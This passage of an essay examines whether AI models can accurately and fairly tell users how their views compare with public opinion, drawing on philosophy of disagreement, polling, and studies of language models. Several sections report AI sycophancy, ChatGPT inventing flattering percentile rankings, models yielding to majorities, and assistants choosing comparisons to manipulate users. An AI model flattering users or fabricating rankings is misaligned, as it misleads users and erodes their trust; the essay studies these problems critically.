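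Christensen (2014) takes a similar position in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*. In one example, two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The one who got $43 can't dismiss the other by saying "the answer is $43, so she must have made a mistake", because that relies on the calculation in dispute. But a man at a music contest who thinks his son played best is easier to dismiss, since you can know that parents overrate their children without relying on your opinion of the performances.

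Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. On that view, if one person is 80% confident of something and their peer is 20% confident, both should move to 50%, whatever their evidence supports. Kelly objects that this makes the evidence irrelevant once they have compared opinions. He argues that someone who judged the evidence correctly should move less than someone who misjudged it.

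Kelly doesn't think you can ignore your peers, though. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues, who independently tell her it's flawed. They are wrong, but she can't be certain of that, so she should become less confident. On his "total evidence view", her proof and her colleagues' opinions both count, and the opinions count for more as more colleagues reach them independently.

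*More hope for conciliationism* notes that the view that you should move towards your peers has since attracted mostly criticism. One difficulty is that the equal weight view seems to undermine itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it, so anyone who did would have to become less sure of it.

For a user looking at a poll, this dispute matters less than it might seem. Elga and Christensen both say that a full account would have to consider how much people's opinions depend on one another, and Kelly says that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction about language, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. A poll of them would largely measure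 how many had been taught at each university.

### Is a member of the public your peer?

On Elga's definition, the answer depends on the question and the user. Someone who has never thought about whether fines for not voting raise turnout has little reason to think they are more likely to be right than a random adult. A user who has spent an evening reading studies on the subject has some reason to think so, because many of the people polled probably answered within seconds.

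On moral and political questions, few people count their opponents as peers. Elga describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether people have souls and whether rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of this. So Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even before considering the question itself, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own.

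This makes it suspiciously easy to dismiss anyone who disagrees with you about many things. Elga replies that Ann should still listen to Beth's arguments, and that, on his view, most people should defer to others much more than they do. Christensen suggests in *Disagreement as Evidence* that if Ann thinks honesty, intelligence and knowledge of the arguments lead people to the truth, she can judge Beth on those without first settling who is right about souls.

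But Christensen's own principle gives a user who sees a poll little reason to change their mind. He thinks you should move towards the views of people who disagree with you only as far as you have good reason, independent of the dispute, to think that they are well informed and likely to have reasoned well. He says this kind of respect "must be earned". A user who sees a poll learns almost nothing about the respondents except their answers.

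People who know less than you can still outweigh you if there are enough of them. In an example from Kelly, you estimate the share of black marbles in an urn after seeing ten draws, and other people each see six. Your estimate is better than any one of theirs, but if they saw different draws, combining enough of their estimates gives a better one than yours.

Suppose a user is 70% sure that a fine would raise turnout, which is odds of 2.3 to 1. If members of the public are independent and each right 52% of the time, each person in the margin against the user divides those odds by 52/48, or 1.083. A margin of 11 people divides them by 2.4, which makes the user's view more likely wrong than right. But if the public gets its views from the ten newspapers, a 600 to 400 majority against the user divides the odds by only 1.2. The user's confidence should then fall from 70% to about 67%, or by less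 if they got their own view from the same newspapers.

### What kind of question is it?

Experts largely agree on the safety of genetically modified food. Suppose that scientists are right about such questions 80% of the time, and that they share so many methods and journals that their agreement amounts to only three independent opinions. Each opinion multiplies the odds that they are right by 4 (80 ÷ 20), so three opinions turn even odds into 64 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show how a few well-informed opinions can be better evidence than a large public majority. Similarly, for the user who has 12 drinks a week, medical research can be evidence that this amount is harmful, but the fact that most people drink less is not.

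Crowds sometimes beat experts. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, contestants could ask the studio audience or phone a knowledgeable friend, and Kelly reports that the audience was much more likely to be right. The likely reason is that ignorant people's guesses cancel out. If 20 people out of 100 know the answer and the other 80 guess evenly among four options, the right answer gets 40 votes and each wrong one gets 20. But people who know little about genetically modified food don't guess at random. Many have heard the same alarming stories, so their errors add up.

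An appeal to experts also has to give the user a reason to trust them. Christensen discusses a 2012 Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans said that God created humans in roughly their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. Some of these creationists don't accept biologists as authorities, so telling them that biologists accept evolution won't change their minds. Christensen still doesn't think the creationists' disagreement should make him doubt evolution, because he has no independent reason to think they are likely to be right.

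When a factual question has no experts, the public can be the best source. Nobody is an authority on whether a particular bus usually runs late, but its passengers have each seen it on different mornings. Christensen argues that when experts have disagreed for decades, their methods can't be very reliable. That is a reason for everyone, including the majority, to be less confident, not a reason to adopt the majority's view.

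Whether a state should punish people for not voting is largely a question of values. Condorcet's theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, and philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have one. Even if they do, respondents may not have been answering the moral question. Some may have said what they thought best for the country, and others what would suit them. A user can also accept that the majority should decide whether to introduce fines without accepting that it is right about them, because a democracy gives people a vote as a right, whether or not they are good judges.

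Matters of taste may have no correct answer. If nine in ten people enjoy coriander and the user hates it, the user hasn't made a mistake. The figure might help someone who has never tried coriander predict whether they will like it, but anyone who has tasted it has better evidence.

Sometimes the right choice depends on what other people do. A visitor who asks which side of the road to drive on needs to know what everyone else does, and so does someone choosing a messaging app to reach their friends. In these cases of coordination, the majority can't be mistaken in the usual sense, because its behaviour makes the answer correct. An assistant therefore can't answer the question properly without saying what most people do.

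### When a minority knows better

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) found a way to get more information from a poll than the majority's answer. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes, presumably because they could see why others would be fooled. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than people had predicted and "no" got more, so the method correctly picked "no".

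To explain why this works, the researchers imagine two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes, and if it weren't, 60% would, so the majority would say yes in either world. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so they predict that somewhere between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, below their predictions, which shows that Philadelphia isn't the capital.

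Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In the general knowledge study, most of the average predictions were close to an even split. When people predict 50% for everything, any answer with a majority is surprisingly popular, so the method picks the same answer as the vote.

The method also helped with art prices. When professionals judged a work worth $100,000, each had about a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so they guessed low when unsure. The vote counted this shared knowledge again for every person. The method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes for a high price instead of 50%.

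Prelec and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the method picks the best answer given the evidence people have. If that evidence is misleading, the answer can still be wrong. To use the method, an assistant would also need a poll that asked people for their predictions, and most polls don't ask for them.

Pluralistic ignorance is a further problem. On average, the Saudi husbands in Riyadh underestimated each other's support for women working outside the home. That made "yes" surprisingly popular, probably because the men had kept their views private, not because some of them knew something the others didn't. A false belief could be surprisingly popular for the same reason. If 20% of people privately believed a conspiracy theory but were too embarrassed to say so, others might predict that only 5% did, and the method would pick the conspiracy theory.

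## Can an assistant know where a user stands, and will it say so accurately?

An assistant needs reliable information about both the population's views and the user's before it can truthfully tell someone that only one in five adults shares their view. It also has to report both when the user won't like the result.

### How good is the poll?

Even a well-run poll gives only an estimate. If a pollster asks a random sample a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) of the true share, p, in about 95% of samples, where n is the sample size. With an even split, that margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and about 10 for 100 people.

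A national poll of 1,000 adults might include only 100 people under 25. If 20% of the full sample and 20% of the under-25s favour compulsory voting, an assistant can fairly safely tell a supporter that "one in five adults agrees with you", but the true figure for people under 25 could easily be from 12% to 28%.

The formula covers only random sampling error. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, note that response rates to telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018, and the few who still answer may differ from the rest. Polls also sample different groups. They used two polls that asked about Kamala Harris on the same five days in August 2024, one of adults online and one of likely voters by telephone. An assistant that quoted either as "what Americans think" would hide a choice of reference group.

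The choice of question can matter more than sampling error. In a survey of 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, and 89% wanted their governments to do more (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*). Someone who is lukewarm about climate action could therefore be in a minority of about one in three or one in nine, depending on which question the assistant uses. The survey also dates from 2021 and 2022, and a worldwide figure may not reflect opinion in the user's own country.

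### What models know without looking it up

An assistant that can search the web may find a suitable poll. If it can't, it may rely on what its language model learned about public opinion in training.

Early researchers mostly asked models to play survey respondents. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that models came closer to human survey answers before companies trained them to be assistants than afterwards. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that the simulated answers varied too little, so a model that plays 100 different voters tends to give rather similar answers for all of them.

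Asking the model directly for the percentages works better. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tried both methods with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions that about 60,000 Americans had answered. They split the public into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, and the direct estimate was closer to the truth in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question.

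Researchers often measure such errors by the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the estimate to match the survey. Suppose a poll on compulsory voting finds 20% in favour, 45% against and 35% with no opinion, and a model estimates 30%, 40% and 30%. The estimate is 10 points too high for "in favour" and 5 points too low for each of the other options, so 10% of the answers would have to move.

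*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 estimated how people had answered 59 questions about the economy, it assigned about 14% of answers to the wrong option. Dividing the answers equally among the four options would have misplaced 27%, about twice as many. Some of the model's error may reflect changes in opinion, since the survey took place in 2019 and the model had learned from text written years later.

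*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models more broadly, on 20 datasets that covered moral dilemmas and economic choices as well as opinions. Predicting an equal split across the possible answers scored 0, and matching people's actual answers perfectly scored 100. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Opus 4.6's result on the economic questions would be about 48 on roughly the same scale, though the questions were different. Models were less accurate about specific groups, especially religious and ideological ones, than about whole populations. Only eight of the 20 datasets came from representative samples, so a model could score well on the others without being able to predict what the wider population thinks.

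Newer models do better when they are given the national result for each question. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 that result and asked them to predict how a particular group, such as an age band, had answered. The models misplaced about 6% of answers. Most of this accuracy came from the national result, since assuming that every group answered like the whole country misplaced only about 7% across the larger set of surveys from which Imam drew these cases. The models got the direction of a group's difference from the country right about 80% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Imam, who founded a company that sells such simulations, didn't test whether the models could supply the national results themselves.

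A small error can also reverse what the assistant tells a user. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that two sets of percentages can be similar overall but differ on which answer is most common. If 52% of adults oppose a policy and the model estimates 48%, it is off by only four percentage points, but it will tell a supporter that they are in the majority when they aren't.

Parikh and colleagues found much larger errors in the 2024 American election. Each day, nine combinations of model and search tool predicted how voters would describe their opinion of Harris in exit polls. All nine overstated how many people viewed her favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the average of the real polls, and GPT-4o predicted well over 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller. Models with web access weren't consistently more accurate, although polls were easy to find online. These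 models are now old, and predicting an exit poll is harder than reporting last week's survey. Still, giving a model access to polls doesn't guarantee that its answer will match them.

An assistant might also want to know what people guess about the majority, since a comparison only tells people something new if they guessed wrong. For each of the 125 countries, Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict people's average guess of how many others would give 1% of their income. Given only the country's name, the models missed by 8 to 13 points on average. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. When the researchers added the real level of support, the Claude and Llama models' average error fell to about 5 points, but the GPT and Gemini models got worse because they relied too heavily on that figure. Asking users for their guess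 is easier and more accurate.

### A product's users are not the population

An AI company can count its own users almost perfectly, which makes them a convenient reference group. ChatGPT's year-end recap, for example, ranked how much people chatted compared with other users. Comparing a user's opinions with those of other users could be badly misleading.

If 30% of adults used an assistant, and 34% of those users favoured compulsory voting compared with 14% of everyone else, overall support would be 20% (0.30 × 34 + 0.70 × 14). A company that surveyed only its users would report 34%. Surveying more users wouldn't correct this, because a larger sample reduces sampling error but not the 14-point gap between users and the whole population.

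People who bring up compulsory voting in a chat are an even narrower group. They probably care about it more than most users, and some are only writing an essay. A count of the opinions in their messages would reflect who talks about the subject rather than what the population thinks.

### Reading the user

When a user says they have 12 drinks a week, the assistant has a number to compare with the population. The strength of a user's support for compulsory voting is harder to judge from a few messages, and small errors in judging it produce large errors in the user's rank.

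Suppose researchers could score every adult's support for compulsory voting, and the scores followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An assistant reads one user's messages and estimates the user's score at +1, which is higher than 84% of adults. Its estimates vary around a person's true score with a standard deviation of 0.5.

When the assistant reads a user's score as +1, the best estimate of the true score is closer to the average. The reading could come from someone at +0.5 whom the assistant read too high, or someone at +1.5 whom it read too low, and there are about 2.7 times as many people at +0.5. Households with unusually low meter readings tend to use more electricity the next time for the same reason. A range of about 1 point on either side of the reading (1.96 × 0.5), from the 51st to the 98th percentile, doesn't account for how the population is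 spread.

To allow for this, the assistant should multiply its reading by 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²), which gives 0.8. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(0.5² ÷ (1 + 0.5²)), or about 0.45. The 95% range runs from −0.08 to 1.68, or about the 47th percentile to the 95th. Telling the user "You support this more strongly than 84% of adults" would be far too precise, since they might be slightly less supportive than average.

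| Error in the assistant's reading | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83rd percentile | 68th to 92nd |
| 0.5 | 79th percentile | 47th to 95th |
| 1 | 69th percentile | 19th to 97th |

None of the studies here measured this error in ordinary chats, but research on simulated people suggests it is large. Imam cites a project that interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI copy of each one. The copies predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people repeated their own answers when asked again. So if someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, their copy would be right about 68% of the time. An assistant can't be more certain of an opinion than the person who holds it, and few users tell it as much about their politics as they would in a two-hour interview.

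Knowing a user's background doesn't make up for this. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), simulated respondents mostly reflect what a model assumes about their country. Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. When Grief-Albert and colleagues had three models trained as assistants play Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and members of other groups, the simulated groups' answers differed about twice as much as the real groups' answers. An assistant that learned a user was conservative and guessed their other views could easily place them too far from the average. Privacy is another reason to be cautious about inferring opinions people haven't stated.

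The assistant can avoid most of the difficulty of placing a user by asking them the same question the pollster asked. If the user says they favour compulsory voting, the assistant can report the share of adults who gave that answer, with no need to estimate the user's percentile. It needs a percentile only to compare how strongly people feel, which requires a poll that measured strength of feeling.

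### Would it tell the user?

An assistant with good figures could still distort them to please the user. This would be a form of sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in all 11 models they tested. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

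That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, which is larger than a relative increase of 49%. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would give only 58%. The Decoder reports a gap of 38 points for the least sycophantic model and 55 for the most.

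Another part of the study comes closer to testing comparisons. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which is evidence of an injunctive norm, at least among Reddit users who vote on these posts. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They might have done better if asked what most people would think, but about half of these replies would have misled a poster who wanted to know how others would see their behaviour.

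The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that they rated both kinds as equally objective, so users may not notice when an assistant has softened a comparison.

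Flattery can also distort people's sense of their own rank. Steve Rathje and colleagues had about 3,300 Americans chat with AI models in three experiments, most of them about political subjects such as gun control. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to validate the participant's views. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that talking to these chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, and strengthened their belief that they were better than average on desirable traits. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the researchers' own paper, lists intelligence and empathy among these traits in its abstract.

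In these experiments, a chatbot's agreement about politics was apparently enough, without any invented statistics, to make people think more highly of themselves in general. Participants also tended to see the chatbots that validated their views as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. An assistant that tells someone they are in a small minority may therefore lose credibility, even if the figure is right.

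Assistants may be less sycophantic than some of this research suggests. The chatbots in Rathje's experiments flattered people because the researchers told them to, and many of the models Cheng tested are now old. Nolan reported in Fortune that OpenAI, in its published guidance, tells its assistant to act as a "firm sounding board" when users ask for criticism of their ideas. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models on 30 tasks and found no substantial trend towards more sycophancy over time. Human Progress quotes a surprising finding from what appears to be the same study, which had 1,500 participants. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings even though the model was measurably sycophantic, so flattering language doesn't always come with a one-sided answer.

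How much a model yields to users also depends on the subject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often a model agreed with users who took opposite sides.

| Subject | Agreement with one side | Agreement with the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 100% | 95% |
| City or country | 90% | 90% |
| Remote work | 100% | 10% |
| Vegetarianism | 85% | 0% |
| Evolution | 0% | 100% |

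Agreeing with both cat lovers and dog lovers does little harm. The model stuck to the facts on evolution, which is encouraging for the user who avoids genetically modified food. It mostly took one side on remote work and vegetarianism, whatever the user thought, so an assistant's own leaning could also affect how it presents a poll on a question such as compulsory voting.

Users may state what other people think as confidently as they state their own opinions, but claims about what others think can be factually wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's incorrect belief an average of 63.7% of the time when the user simply stated it, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Models might also agree with a user who wrongly claims that "most people agree with me about compulsory voting", though the study used different kinds of questions.

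### Invented percentiles

Some users have asked ChatGPT how they compare with others and posted the replies. *What my AI use reveals about me* reports that ChatGPT placed the writer in the "top 5–10 percent" of users for depth of conversation and the "top 1–2 percent" for combining subjects such as law, business and health. In *ChatGPT says I am rare and nonlinear*, ChatGPT told a user that there might be only a few hundred users like them among millions, and the user wondered whether this was just flattery.

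Nothing in either post indicates that ChatGPT had data on other users, and nothing measures how well someone combines law with health. ChatGPT probably invented the figures, and a made-up percentile is worse than ordinary praise because it looks like a measurement.

These are two anecdotes, and people are more likely to post a striking ranking than a dull one. There seems to be no published test of how often assistants invent percentiles, or whether the invented ones tend to flatter the user. The nearest count comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages and claimed that others admired the user in 3.6%. It studied conversations in which people had developed delusions, so the rates for ordinary users are probably much lower.

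### Models follow majorities too

Sycophancy moves an assistant towards the user's view, but hearing what a majority thinks can move it away. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. To find out which words each model favoured, they asked it 100 times to fill the gap in a sentence such as "the ______ destruction of the rainforest". They then offered it a choice of words, first without mentioning other participants and then after telling it that they had all picked a word it had chosen less often.

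When one other participant picked a word the model had often used, the model's use of that word rose by 22 percentage points, compared with 49 points when ten did. When ten participants picked a word the model had never used but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, the model's use of it rose by 30 points. There was no effect for a word that changed the sentence's meaning. With ten participants and a word the model already favoured, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

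In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues had models vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. They gave each model a private preference and told it that some of the others preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models were more likely to switch if their vote would be public rather than anonymous, and five were more likely to switch if it would affect how others evaluated them. Following others can be sensible when several answers are plausible, since their choices may carry information, but that doesn't justify switching in a vote about preferences. The models had learned to behave as people do under social pressure, though they don't necessarily feel it.

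Neither experiment involved polls or policies. If the results apply to them too, models should conform least when one answer is clearly right and most on questions such as compulsory voting, where they find more than one answer plausible. An assistant that reads a poll before answering might then tell the user that 80% of adults don't support the policy and add that it finds the case against stronger. The user would take this as two pieces of evidence, although the poll might have influenced the assistant's assessment.

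## When does a true comparison become pressure or manipulation?

Suppose an assistant tells a user "82% of adults disagree with you", and the figure comes from a sound national poll. The assistant could be manipulating the user even though it isn't lying. Whether it is depends partly on what manipulation means, and philosophers disagree about that.

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure.

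### Three accounts and one sentence

Taken literally, bypassing reason means changing what people do without any thought, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Neither a sentence about a poll nor a guilt trip does that, so this definition leaves out much of what people call manipulation.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Noggle quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The user can see the 82%, but not whether the assistant looked up figures for five groups and chose the one that made the user seem most unusual. That choice could be manipulative under this definition. Noggle objects that a lot of manipulation is obvious. For example, a teenager whose friends are pushing them to smoke knows what the friends want.

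The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) uses a broader definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calling an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thinks it's hard to complain of manipulation when someone is only giving facts, unless the facts fix people's attention on one aspect of a situation. One of his examples is a compulsory label on genetically modified food. The label would be accurate, but critics can plausibly call it manipulative because it might alarm shoppers without good reason. Similarly, a user who was weighing how fines affect turnout might hear the 82% and start thinking about being outnumbered instead.

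On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, too much attention to something unimportant, or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Sunstein has moved closer to this view. In a summary of his latest book, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, he describes manipulation as trickery that stops people from deliberating. An assistant would be tricking the user if it mentioned the 82% to make them feel ashamed of a reasonable opinion or think the poll had settled the question.

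The pressure account covers cases that involve no trick. Noggle's list of manipulative tactics includes nagging, and convincing people that their friends will disapprove of their choice. "82% of adults disagree with you" puts little pressure on the user by itself, because most of those adults are strangers who will never find out what the user thinks. "Most of your colleagues disagree with you" could put much more pressure on them. An assistant could also press the user by bringing up the 82% every time they defend their view. Noggle cites an example from medical ethics in which a patient takes a drug without being convinced by the doctor, because refusing would upset the doctor. People who rely on an assistant every day might give in to it for similar reasons.

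If pressure is a form of manipulation, then pressuring a user is one way of manipulating them. Noggle's own theory is that trickery and pressure both work by leading people into mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets them to act against their better judgment. A user who still believes in compulsory voting but signs a petition against it, just to stop feeling odd, would be giving in to pressure in this sense.

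Many of these definitions assume that the manipulator intends something, which makes them hard to apply to software. If a company rewards a model for keeping people chatting, the model may learn to choose whichever comparisons keep them chatting, although nobody planned it. Noggle describes several possible answers, including Michael Klenk's view that manipulation means influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them good reasons. By that standard, an assistant can manipulate users without any plan to deceive them, and a company that never checks how its assistant chooses comparisons shares the blame.

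### What people add to a true figure

People can deceive each other without saying anything false. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes a seller who truthfully cites "dozens of satisfied customers" for a pain remedy, though there is no evidence that it works. The buyers draw the false conclusion themselves. A user who hears that 82% of adults disagree with them might similarly conclude that they must be wrong, or that most people think badly of them.

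There is good evidence that people infer what others approve of from what is common. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) reported six online studies with 2,671 people. Participants gave their views on various behaviours before and after being told that either 20% or 80% of people did them. When they learned that a behaviour was common, they thought others approved of it more and judged it more moral themselves. Learning that it was uncommon shifted their views the other way, but by less.

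Participants changed their beliefs about what other people consider moral more than they changed their own moral judgments. Both changed more for fairness and social conventions than for harm and personal preferences. Deutchman and colleagues studied a limited set of behaviours and no opinions on policies, so their results may not carry over fully to compulsory voting. If they do, "82% disagree with you" would change the user's belief about what other people consider moral (the injunctive norm), even though the poll didn't measure that.

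People seem to infer mainly from what others do to what they approve of, rather than the reverse. *Norm nudging and twisting preferences* (Bicchieri, 2023) describes an experiment about a game in which players rolled a die in private and earned money if they reported a five. People who heard that most players hadn't lied tended to assume that most disapproved of lying, but people who heard that most disapproved still expected a considerable share to have lied.

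Inferring approval from behaviour can go badly wrong. For example, few Saudi husbands had wives with jobs outside the home, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the husbands disapproved of women working.

The word "disagree" can also mislead. "82% disagree with you" is wrong if the 82% includes people with no opinion. "82% don't share your view" would be accurate, but many users would take it to mean the same thing.

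### One user, two majorities

Even if every figure is accurate, the assistant has to choose which one to give. In an invented example, a pollster asks 1,000 adults about compulsory voting, and all of them have an opinion. The user is in favour and supports the same party as 150 of those adults.

| Group | Adults | In favour | Against | What the assistant could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
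| The user's party | 150 | 90 | 60 | "60% of your party's supporters agree with you" |
| Everyone else | 850 | 90 | 760 | "89% of people outside your party disagree with you" |
| All adults | 1,000 | 180 | 820 | "82% of adults disagree with you" |

An assistant designed to please the user would choose the first sentence, and one designed to change their mind would probably choose the last. The right comparison group depends on what the user wants to know. They need the figure for the party if they plan to propose the policy at a party meeting, and the figure for all adults if they want to know whether it could win a referendum. Neither figure helps much if they are asking whether compulsory voting is right.

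The assistant can also choose when to give the comparison. A user who has already found flaws in the majority's position may grow more confident on learning how many people hold it. The assistant can also choose whether to give only the current figure or to show how it has changed. Peters (2021), in *How (Many) Descriptive Claims About Political Polarization Exacerbate Polarization*, cites an experiment in which researchers told some students that 48% of their fellow students took steps to save water, up from 37% two years earlier. Those students then saved more water than students who heard only the 48% figure.

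An assistant that compares a user's views with other people's has to choose some group and some moment for the comparison, but it can still manipulate the user by choosing the group that will move them most. An AI company might argue that the choice can't be manipulative because the assistant has to make one. People defend other ways of framing a choice with the same argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good counterexample. Passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

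### Can good results justify it?

A nudge steers people towards a choice without taking away their other options. A norm nudge, such as a home energy report, does this by telling them what other people do or approve of. Bicchieri sets out the debate about whether such nudges are legitimate.

Defenders point out that people remain free to choose, and that we are often unaware of what influences us anyway. For example, someone may pick an object because it was on the right of the display, and sincerely give another reason. Critics reply that deliberately exploiting people's biases is hidden manipulation, even if the goal is good and everything people come to believe is true.

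Bicchieri says the answer depends partly on how much weight we give to freedom, autonomy and wellbeing. She argues that a nudge also needs a factual justification, because a policymaker has to know why it would work and whether it might backfire.

The policymaker has to know whether people's behaviour depends on what others do. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road as everyone else, so when Sweden switched sides in 1967, it had to change what drivers expected of each other. Italians drink coffee in the morning regardless of how many others do, so telling them the number would probably achieve little. The policymaker also has to know whose behaviour matters to the recipient. Guests in one American hotel were more likely to reuse their towels when told that most guests in the same room had done so than when told the same about the whole hotel. A similar message had no effect in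 a European study.

The policymaker also has to anticipate what people will infer from a message. Messages that corruption is common and that most people disapprove of it can backfire, because hearing that corruption is common makes it seem more normal. Bicchieri warns that such failures can reduce trust in the sender.

Bicchieri acknowledges that norm nudges use inferences that "may not be rationally warranted", such as concluding that people approve of something because it is common. On the trickery account, a message that works because people draw a faulty conclusion from it is manipulative, even if its purpose is good.

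Norm nudges are easiest to defend for behavior like paying taxes, where one person's choice affects everyone and people widely agree on which choice is better. There is no such agreement on compulsory voting, so an assistant can justify the comparison only as information.

### When people notice the nudge

People can also find a claim about a norm less believable when it is used to nudge them. *Three Essays on Norms* (Bogard, 2022) reports three experiments on this, conducted with Noah Goldstein. In the first, 725 people imagined entering their weight on a dating site. Some saw a pop-up saying that the majority of users are completely honest about their weight. Others imagined reading the same claim in an interview with a site employee. The pop-up group estimated that 49% of users were honest, compared with 55% in the interview group. The pop-up still raised estimates by about 13 percentage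 points relative to no information.

In the second experiment, about grades on a job-search site, people who saw the pop-up estimated that 62% of users were honest, about the same as those who received no information (61%). Those who found the claim for themselves estimated 76%. People who saw the pop-up were also more likely to think that the company was troubled by dishonesty. They seem to have reasoned that a company wouldn't mention honesty unless dishonesty was a problem.

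The third experiment used a roadside sign showing drivers their speed. People who imagined seeing the sign put the share of drivers who had been speeding beforehand about 6 percentage points higher than people who imagined no sign. The difference disappeared when people learned that a computer had chosen the streets at random. The sign made no claim about other drivers, so lower trust in a pop-up than in an interview can't explain this result.

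Bogard measured only what people believed, in imagined situations, so we don't know whether they would have acted differently. His pop-ups also said "the majority", which could mean 51% or 90%, and an exact figure leaves less room for doubt. Still, users who suspect that an assistant is trying to change their behaviour may believe its comparison less. If the assistant has an innocent reason for mentioning the figure, it should probably give that reason.

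### Telling everyone at once

A comparison that barely affects one user could still matter if an assistant gives it to millions. In an invented example, 18% of adults favour a policy. Assistants tell everyone this figure, and one in 20 supporters changes sides. No opponents switch, because they have learned that most people agree with them. Support falls to 17.1%. If this happens every year, support will fall to about 11% after ten years, although nobody has heard a new argument.

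The assistants in this example treat everyone equally and say nothing false. But the majority they report becomes worse evidence each year, as more of its members hold their view only because they followed earlier polls. Real opinion may not behave like this. In experiments with simulated elections, people who saw polls were no more likely on average to support the leading party. Some people also move away from a majority. The example shows only that opinion can drift towards uniformity even when the reporting is even-handed.

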